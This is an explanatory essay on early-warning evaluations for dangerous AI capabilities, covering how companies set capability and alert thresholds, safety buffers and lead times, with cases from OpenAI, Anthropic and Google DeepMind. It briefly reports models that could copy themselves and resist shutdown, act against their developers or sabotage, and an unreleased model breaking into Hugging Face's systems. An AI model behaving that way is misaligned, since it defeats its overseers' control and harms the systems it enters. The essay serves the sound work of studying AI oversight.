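# Early-warning evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities: how capability thresholds work and whether the warnings have come in time

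## What early-warning evaluations are and the argument for relying on them

An early-warning evaluation tests whether an AI model is getting close to an ability that could cause severe harm, so that developers have time to prepare. The abilities that most worry them include breaking into well-defended computer systems and helping a novice make a biological weapon. Three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, included such tests in safety policies they published in 2023 and 2024. Under those policies, the results help each company decide how heavily to guard a model and whether to release it.

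Such tests are needed because developers train a model on a great deal of data and then find out what it has learned to do by trying it, rather than building in abilities one at a time. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost.

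Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) is an example of such a warning. The company, which makes the Claude models, had spent a year testing four model releases, and on 19 March 2025 it reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress. Its models were approaching, and in some cases passing, an undergraduate's skill in cybersecurity and an expert's knowledge in some areas of biology. They were still below the levels at which Anthropic would see a substantially higher risk to national security, but they were moving towards those levels quickly, and Anthropic was spending more on stricter protections to have them ready in time.

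Anthropic had given a weaker warning earlier, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which followed more than 150 hours of probing by biosecurity experts. The company guessed that the biological risks might become real in two to three years if nobody reduced them, and it described the present as a "window" for doing so. The post of March 2025 came 20 months into that window. The 2025 post also made a commercial claim, that this kind of testing helps the company "move faster, not slower", because a developer that has fixed its tests and thresholds beforehand can carry on with more confidence. A good deal therefore depends on the tests, since development continues as long as no result crosses a threshold.

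An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm if nothing prevented it. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or theft of a model, or unauthorised actions by it. A capability threshold is a written description of the level of ability at which a developer says it must have stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of a threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability". The level has to be specified in advance because a threshold set after the results are in cannot serve as a warning.

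The warning has to come before a model reaches the capability threshold, so developers choose a lower test result, the alert threshold, to trigger it. The safety buffer is the difference in ability between the two thresholds. Lead time is the time between the warning and the moment the dangerous capability exists. It depends on the pace of progress as well as the size of the buffer, though people sometimes treat buffer and lead time as the same thing. A buffer that takes a year to cross at one pace takes six months at double the pace.

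### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, names misleading statements, biased decisions and repeated copyrighted text among the usual targets of safety benchmarks. Nobody has promised to act when a model reaches, say, 60% on one of these. An early-warning evaluation may use the same questions, but it sets a threshold in advance and comes with a promise to act if a model reaches it. The test must also be hard enough to show further progress as models improve. Once scores are too high for that, which testers call saturation, the test cannot show that a model is approaching a threshold. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, therefore asked for tasks of widely varying difficulty.

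Some early-warning evaluations are experiments with human participants rather than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one with 50 biology experts and 50 students (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Specialists who didn't know which participants had used the model then graded everyone's answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. The aim was to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already had. OpenAI called the design a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing.

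A pre-release safety check has the narrower purpose of deciding whether a particular model can be released with particular safeguards. An early-warning evaluation is largely about the next model. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to study weaker models before a big training run, use them to forecast what the new model would be able to do, and test again at intervals during training. Waiting until the release date may be too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. The same evaluations can serve both purposes, though. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run them on a version of the model without safeguards to guide its security work, and on a version with safeguards to decide about release.

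Finally, incident monitoring means watching what people do with a model after release. Its evidence is better in one respect, because it concerns real misuse rather than a stand-in for it. Shevlane and colleagues recommended it alongside testing, partly because users find applications that no tester thought of. But monitoring can't detect misuse until somebody attempts it, and for some harms even one successful attempt would be unacceptable. OpenAI took that view in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, where it rejected the idea that it might "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

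### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023 with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research institutes. It addressed harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of test, one for what a model can do and one for whether it is inclined to do harm. As a working rule, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions. They argued that a developer should delay or pause a training run after a worrying result, and could then look for the cause, change the training method, or train a smaller model. They acknowledged that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, with no hint of them in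 weaker models, and that too much faith in good results could lead a company to release a risky model.

Company policies followed within months. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing group ARC Evals, now METR, helped Anthropic write the first of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out a series of safety levels, modelled loosely on those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became too capable for its protections, and it wanted its tests to serve as conservative, early "warning signs".

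OpenAI published its framework that December and explained that it wanted notice because many protections, such as hardened security, take a long time to put in place. In one worked example, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model. They now forecast that, with this technique, the next model will reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk within six months, once it finishes training. They escalate the forecast through a fast-track process, and the company stops training the model until it has sufficient safeguards. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) used the term "early warning evaluations" for tests that alert the company when a model is approaching a threshold, and promised that the company would run them often enough to have notice before the model got there.

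### The argument in five premises

These policies differ in vocabulary and in detail, but much the same argument underlies them all. It has five premises.

1. The danger can be written down as a threshold. Without one, testers can measure perfectly well and have nothing to hold the measurement against. In OpenAI's trial the people with GPT-4 did slightly better, by a margin too small to be conclusive, and the company conceded that it did not know what size of improvement would amount to a meaningful increase in risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a later attempt at common thresholds, still reports important uncertainties, above all in biology.

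2. Test tasks stand for the danger. Nobody can let a model loose on a real power grid to see what happens, so testers use a proxy task, a safe and measurable task in place of the dangerous activity. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, put the condition strictly: a model that cannot do the proxy must also be unable to do the real thing. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail every test and be dangerous all the same.

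3. Scores reflect what the model can really do. This depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with tools, prompting, computing budget or further training. If the testers draw out less than an attacker later will, the alarm stays silent although the ability is there.

4. Progress is slow enough, or predictable enough, to leave lead time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe two ways for this to go wrong. The gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of tests. Or both abilities may arrive together, for instance because one underlying improvement produced them both, and then there is no warning period at all, however often anyone tests.

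5. Someone acts within that time. A company may get its signal on the right day and then explain it away, or begin work on safeguards that take longer to build than the lead time allows.

If all five premises hold, development can safely continue at the present level of protection while the alarm is silent, and there will be time to do more when it sounds. If any one fails, this conclusion no longer follows, however well the others hold. For example, excellent elicitation does not help if the task is irrelevant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has a 90% chance of holding and that the five are independent. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. In reality they are not independent. OpenAI's hypothetical prompting discovery, for instance, would both show that earlier scores had been too low and use up part of the lead time.

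Others have broken the argument into parts in a similar way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers developers a structure for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm in cybersecurity, moving from models of the risk to proxy tasks and then to the set-up of each evaluation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list ten assumptions behind the argument, three about existing models and seven about future ones. They judge that developers cannot at present justify many of them, and want regulators to halt development where the justification is inadequate. All ten concern testing and forecasting, and none is about whether anybody responds to a warning, which is a surprising gap because warnings are meant to prompt a response.

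Barnett and Thiergart point out that when a model succeeds at a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they learn far less about what it cannot do. A warning is therefore much better evidence that a model has an ability than the absence of a warning is that it lacks one, and the policies rely on the weaker inference. Developers can partly compensate by setting the alert level lower, though this produces more false alarms. If an ability arrives without warning and the concern is misuse by people, thorough tests on the finished model can still catch it before release, and the developer can withhold the model, provided that nobody steals it. If the concern is a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, Barnett and Thiergart think that testing after training may come too late, because the damage could already happen during training and internal use.

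### How to judge an alarm

The record provides part of the evidence on whether the method works, and judging it requires a fixed set of verdicts. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a rule for something close to each of the first four verdicts below.

- A timely alarm comes before the dangerous capability exists, and early enough for developers to get safeguards ready. For a model close to the next level, Anthropic promised to stop training until the protections were in place.
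- A late alarm comes after the capability already exists, or so shortly before it that safeguards cannot be ready. Here the company promised to lock down the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to consider deleting them.
- A missed alarm is one that never came: the capability was there, the tests gave no alert, and people learned of it some other way. If a model already on sale turned out to be abler than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and look for an emergency.
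- A false alarm sounds when the model is not near the threshold at all. The remedy was to write better tests before training resumed.
- An alarm that cannot be checked is one for which nobody has the evidence to choose among the other verdicts.

A warning that arrives in time still counts as timely if the company ignores it. In that case, the fifth premise fails.

Timely warnings are the hardest to confirm, because heeding one may prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose a company gets a warning about a model's biology capabilities, adds safeguards, and no attack follows. The model might have been dangerous and the safeguards worked, or it might never have been dangerous. It might also have been dangerous and the safeguards didn't work, but nobody tried to misuse it. Shevlane and colleagues remark that even well-resourced terrorist groups seeking extreme harm often fail,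 so we would expect most years to pass without a successful attack anyway. Failed warnings, by contrast, can be followed by visible harm, so counting visible events will tend to make the method look worse than it is. Counting every year without an attack as a success would be just as misleading in the method's favor.

A partial solution is to ask only when the capability arrived, not whether harm followed. Outsiders can often find this out in cybersecurity, because an engineer can test whether a flaw that a model finds in real software can be exploited. The equivalent test in biology would require making the weapon.

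## How a capability threshold is defined and chosen

Developers choose a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm they fear. They describe who might cause it and how, identify what currently stops those people, and set the threshold at the model ability that would remove that obstacle.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly clear example. The feared harm is a terrorist attack in which people outside any government use a known biological or chemical agent. Such people have usually lacked competence. They can find published methods, but they may not know which ones work or why an experiment has failed. A model that made up for this would remove the obstacle, so OpenAI set its lower biology threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which it defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures this assistance, also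 called uplift, against the tools available in 2021. If testers instead compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any one model crossing the threshold.

Other attackers face other obstacles. For its separate threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for such a specialist. In cybersecurity the obstacle is often labour, because skilled attackers can already break into many networks but each attack takes up their time. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold therefore describes a model that removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale.

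OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be possible to build tests that closely track the danger. Dangers that fall short go on a list for further research, which includes nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. Requiring a test is sensible, since nobody could apply a threshold without one, but it means that even a large danger can lack a threshold because it is hard to measure.

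### Four kinds of threshold

A developer could also base a threshold on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, compares the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. It is easy to measure, and a developer can know before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computing power, and some very large models have only harmless abilities. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

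A risk threshold limits harm directly by setting the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most logical kind of threshold, because harm is what people want to prevent. But AI developers lack the long records of failures that aviation regulators use to calculate risk. Someone also has to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, and the Forum wants many parties to take part in that discussion.

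Outcome thresholds, which Meta adopted in February 2025, start from a list of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them. Testers then check whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The scenarios may stay relevant longer than any particular test. But because the model must uniquely enable a scenario, a model that made an existing way of causing one of these outcomes much easier might not meet the threshold.

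Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold. Capabilities are more directly related to harm than computing power is, and testers can measure a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk. But capability thresholds don't account for how people will use the model after release, which matters because the same ability is more dangerous in a free public chatbot than in a product for fifty vetted laboratories.

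Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on directly, but still useful for explaining why a capability threshold is set where it is.

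### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that ten people a year would try to use a particular model to cause a biological attack, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success. Society has somehow decided that it will tolerate at most 100 additional expected deaths a year from the model. The calculation is:

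additional expected deaths = number of attackers × (chance with the model − chance without it) × deaths per attack

With ten attackers and 10,000 deaths per attack, the chance of success can rise by at most 100 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The limit is therefore 0.2%, double the 0.1% chance without the model.

The next step is to turn this limit into an ability. Suppose the main obstacle is one stage of laboratory work, which 2% of novices complete unaided, and those who complete it have a 5% chance of getting through everything else. Multiplying the two gives the starting figure of 0.1%. If the model helps only with the laboratory stage, the limit is reached when 4% of novices complete that stage. A developer could then write the threshold as "doubles the share of novices who complete the laboratory stage".

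The number of attackers is probably the hardest input to estimate. The table shows the effect of making it ten times larger or smaller. The last column is the approximate number of people a trial would need in each of its two groups, one with the model and one without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Attackers a year | Highest tolerable chance of success | Novices completing the laboratory stage | People needed in each half of a trial |
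|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 22% | 40 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 2.2% | 80,000 |

So a tenfold error in one input can turn a threshold of "eleven times as good" into "twice as good", or "twice as good" into "a tenth better". A tenfold error in the deaths per attack has the same effect, and if both errors are in the same direction, the permitted increase is wrong by a factor of a hundred. An error in the chance of success without the model changes the relative improvement but not the permitted increase. If that chance is 1% rather than 0.1%, the permitted increase is still 0.1 percentage points, but this is an improvement of a tenth rather than a doubling.

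The trial sizes in the last column are also discouraging. OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 people with GPT-4 and 50 without, which is about enough for the top row but far too few for the others. A company could carefully derive a threshold from a tolerable risk and still be unable to afford an experiment that would show whether a model has crossed it. Safeguards would also change the calculation, because they reduce the number of attackers who get any help. Capability thresholds deliberately exclude safeguards because they are meant to show when safeguards are needed.

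### The wordings at three companies

None of the three leading companies includes a number of tolerable deaths in its thresholds. OpenAI has two levels: High, which requires strong safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the table uses the September 2025 version. For Anthropic, the table uses version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

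| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws of operational value | Gives novices meaningful help, relative to 2021 tools, in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, with no human intervention; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a regulated or new one with no human intervention |
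| Anthropic | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and deploy weapons capable of catastrophic damage; or, for new weapons, substitutes for scarce world-leading experts |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic probably has no cyber threshold because it defines catastrophe more narrowly than OpenAI does. Anthropic reserves the word for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas OpenAI includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd "even now". The omission is also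 a practical problem for early warning, because a company cannot warn that a model is nearing a threshold it has not written.

Google DeepMind's wording combines capability and risk. It refers to "expected harm", which is a measure of risk, so determining whether a model has crossed the threshold requires something like the calculation above, with all its uncertain inputs.

All three companies have revised their frameworks or said they will. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that call for the strictest treatment. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower tier called Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, these trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025.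 In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the framework. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definition of Critical on 1 September 2026.

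Anthropic changed its policy the most. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The thresholds, which in 2023 were Anthropic's own commitments, are now partly recommendations to the whole industry.

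Then, in May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. The article also reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may already give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and the new text does identify the obstacle better than the old one did. Mowshowitz objects that it leaves out every way of helping other than replacing an expert. His objection seems logically right to me, since a model could make each of those few hundred specialists much more productive without replacing any of them. Because Anthropic changed the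 threshold when its models may have already reached the old one, it could have been correcting a mistake or avoiding an alarm, and outsiders have little evidence for deciding which.

### One definition taken apart

Even a threshold that stays the same needs interpreting. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is a good one to examine because the company has actually applied it, to its model Astra. A model can meet it in either of two ways, and the first is the ability to develop working zero-day exploits, meaning attacks on flaws that nobody able to fix them yet knows about. Tests can settle some of the phrases and not others:

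- **"Functional"** is easy to settle. Testers run the exploit, and it either takes control of the target or does not.
- **"Zero-day"** is nearly as easy. Testers report the flaw to the people who maintain the software and learn whether it was new to them.
- **"Of all severity levels"** is ambiguous. Engineers do grade flaws by severity, so a test could count how many a model finds in each grade. But a model that found only the gravest flaws would fail on a literal reading, which OpenAI can hardly have intended.
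- **"Many"** has no number attached. Testers can count the systems a model has broken into, but they have nothing to compare the count with. The expert assessments that OpenAI described for Astra covered a browser and an operating system.
- **"Hardened"** is a matter of degree. A test can settle it only after somebody has specified the defences, for instance a named browser with all its updates and its standard protections switched on.
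- **"Real-world critical systems"** is partly out of reach, because testers have to use proxies. A laboratory copy of a power station's software leaves out the staff and procedures that help to defend the real one.
- **"Without human intervention"** looks like a plain fact that anyone could check in the logs. But people choose the target, build the model's tools and start the run, and a definition has to settle which of these count as intervention.

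The second way for a model to meet the threshold is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given a "high level desired goal". Testers can check their instructions to see how much guidance they gave. Experts have to judge whether a strategy is new, and they may disagree.

The word "can" in a threshold does not specify how often the model must succeed or how much the attempts may cost. A model that succeeds once in a thousand expensive attempts and one that succeeds half the time both "can" do the task in some sense, but the first is much less useful to an attacker.

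OpenAI's summary of the definition is looser than the formal wording. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company explained that a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help at two steps out of fifty would arguably meet this description but not the formal definition. The summary also drops the word "critical" before "systems". The post quotes the formal conditions in full, so it isn't misleading, but the difference shows how far two honest readings can diverge.

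OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by adding, for example, a list of ten software products, a required success rate and a limit on cost. But the threshold would then be narrower. A model could be dangerous in a way the list did not cover, and developers might concentrate on the ten products.

### Crossing a threshold and being unable to rule it out

A test result can show that a model has crossed a threshold or is safely below it, but very often it shows neither. A company's rule for handling inconclusive results can matter more than the exact wording of the threshold.

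Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold. A company that waits for proof of danger will treat the model as safe, while a company that must first rule the danger out will treat it as dangerous. The second rule is more cautious, and it places the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model and gains most from releasing it.

The second rule is also harder to satisfy because, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, a model failing a test proves little. If a model fails 30 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that limit applies only to the tasks tested, under the test's conditions.

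OpenAI used both standards in 2026, one after the other. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Because OpenAI had acted on the weaker finding, the stricter controls had already applied for more than three weeks.

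OpenAI had taken a broader precaution the year before. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level in cybersecurity. Safeguards then no longer depend on a test result, which removes the danger of missing the point at which a model reaches High.

Anthropic has used the cautious standard for longer. From October 2024, its policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of passing tests fixed beforehand. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

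This standard gets harder to meet as models improve, even if they remain below the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one. This is a reasonable response, because if testers can no longer rule out a threshold for any new model, that finding stops distinguishing one model from another, and the useful question becomes whether the safeguards are good enough.

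### An alternative for biological tools

The biology thresholds above suit general-purpose models that people consult for advice. They fit specialised AI tools that work on proteins or genetic sequences less well. Such a tool may be useless to a novice and still give a trained biologist an ability nobody had before.

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon, Hoard and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "if-then" scheme that links particular hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds, and each threshold to a policy response. The researchers, who work with the policy institute RAND, include steps that policymakers can take before a capability arrives. To take an invented case, *if* a tool can redesign a toxin so that companies selling synthetic DNA no longer recognise the order, *then* those companies must adopt a better screening method, which a government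 agency has already paid to develop.

Company policies also have an if-then structure, but they make the company that built the model responsible for the response. Berke and colleagues address public as well as private decision-makers, and they argue that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in biological tools. This wider audience makes sense because anyone can keep a copy of a tool that its makers have published openly. The makers can no longer withhold it, so the remaining defences are in places such as DNA suppliers and public health agencies. The scheme still faces the problems of definition, because somebody has to decide when the "if" condition has been met.

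### The objection that thresholds are vague and arbitrary

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored less than 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate. The researchers criticise thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. They explain that a company that never states its tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders cannot see when the company has become more lenient.

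Some thresholds were arbitrary. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, and the company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. In 2024 it decided that the abilities it had described did not require stronger safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would only trigger further testing. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automating AI research twice between April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

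One reply to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary is that any line on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary. The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood could be slightly higher or lower, and it works because everybody knows in advance where it is. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that without thresholds set beforehand, companies would make their safety decisions ad hoc. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well but is less convincing about vagueness, because the alcohol limit is a number that a machine can check, unlike "many hardened systems."

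A second reply is that it is too early to set precise thresholds. SaferAI's researchers themselves allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and the worked example shows how easily a precise figure can rest on a guess. A vague threshold can also be useful. OpenAI never defined "many", but it still slowed its work on Astra when the model came close enough to the threshold that reasonable people could disagree about whether it had crossed it.

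The third reply concerns honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, judges that it is on balance better for a company to be open about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. On this view, a flexible threshold that a company intends to follow is better than an exact one it will abandon under pressure.

These replies are good enough to justify thresholds as a method, but they don't answer the narrower objection that the same company writes the threshold, interprets it, and can rewrite it as its models approach it. More exact wording would help only a little. It would help more if companies kept the old wording in force alongside the new for a time and published the result under both, so that rewording a threshold could not hide a change in the model.

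## How far below the threshold an alert must be set

An alert threshold gives developers time to prepare only if they set it far enough below the capability threshold. The gap they need depends mainly on how fast models are improving, how often developers test them and how long safeguards take to build.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind bases its safety buffer on its testing schedule. Under version 3.1 of its framework, an alert should show that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the progress models could make between assessments. The alert can draw on test results, expert judgement or other information. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

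The framework does not fix the time between full assessments. The company runs one before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Between full assessments, it checks new versions for large gains, sometimes with lighter forms of the same tests. This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless testing, but outsiders will find it hard to calculate the necessary buffer because they don't know how long the longest gap will be.

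After an alert, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable, the plan may instead be to update the alert threshold. Raising the threshold is the right response to a false alarm, but it shrinks the buffer, so a company that did it after every alert would end up with no warning.

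Google DeepMind also says that it cannot always foresee which safeguards a future model will need, and that it may choose specific ones only when a model reaches the threshold. A buffer is much less useful in that case, since it is meant to give people time to build the safeguards before then.

### Anthropic's testing intervals

Anthropic's older, more precise rule tied testing to "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the computing power. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of training. It also had to test every three months, because better prompting and tools can improve a model after training.

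The same policy called for a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model falls just short of the alert threshold at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves room for another 1.5-fold increase before it reaches the capability threshold. At a hypothetical growth rate of tenfold a year, the fourfold increase would take about seven months and the remaining 1.5-fold increase about two. At a hundredfold a year, both would take half as long. A compute rule therefore brings the next test forward when progress speeds up, unlike a calendar rule.

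Two months is not long to build safeguards, but Anthropic had promised to pause training if they weren't ready. A company that pauses can use a small buffer, at least for its own models, because they stop gaining capabilities during the pause. If it intends to keep training, the buffer must also cover the time needed to build the safeguards.

In practice, Anthropic could not establish the sixfold buffer. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to do so, because its techniques could not confidently predict the size of a buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also found that the latest tests had finished three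 days after the three-month deadline, and that the delay had improved them. It extended the testing interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

From then on, Anthropic had to run a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, kept this rule. Each assessment had to include informal forecasts of how much the results would improve by the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This limit enlarges the buffer by slowing the model's progress, which is useful when it is too late to lower the alert threshold.

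Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026 and replaced it with a publishing schedule. It now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The reports consider safeguards and overall risk as well as test scores, so they may be more informative than the old assessments. But the policy no longer specifies a buffer or a fixed amount of progress that triggers a test. For its threshold on automated AI research, the policy says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", which would restore something like an alert threshold.

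People can also disagree about whether a particular line is the alert or the danger. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company's report on Claude 3 Opus had treated a line as a "yellow line", or early warning, when the policy had made it the threshold itself. A commenter from Anthropic replied that this was only a difference in terminology. That may be true in this case, but if a company starts treating a capability threshold as an early warning, it has raised the real threshold without saying so.

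METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy, avoids this confusion by having developers publish two scores. One is an early-warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability. The other is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. Anyone can then see the buffer between the two scores and notice if it shrinks.

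### The lead-time arithmetic

The factors above fit into one formula:

lead time left = doubling time × number of doublings between alert and threshold − longest gap between tests − time needed to build safeguards

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose, using invented levels, that the alert is set at one-hour tasks and the capability threshold at eight-hour tasks. A model's time horizon has to double three times to go from the alert to the threshold, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Suppose also that the developer tests every six months and needs six months to build safeguards.

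The table shows the result for three doubling times. The first two are published estimates, which the section on forecasting explains, and the third is hypothetical. The last column gives the highest level at which the developer could set the alert and still finish its safeguards in time.

| Doubling time | Time from alert to threshold | Lead time left | Highest workable alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
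| 8 months | 24 months | 12 months | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 14.1 months | 2.1 months | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| 2 months | 6 months | −6 months | 7.5 minutes |

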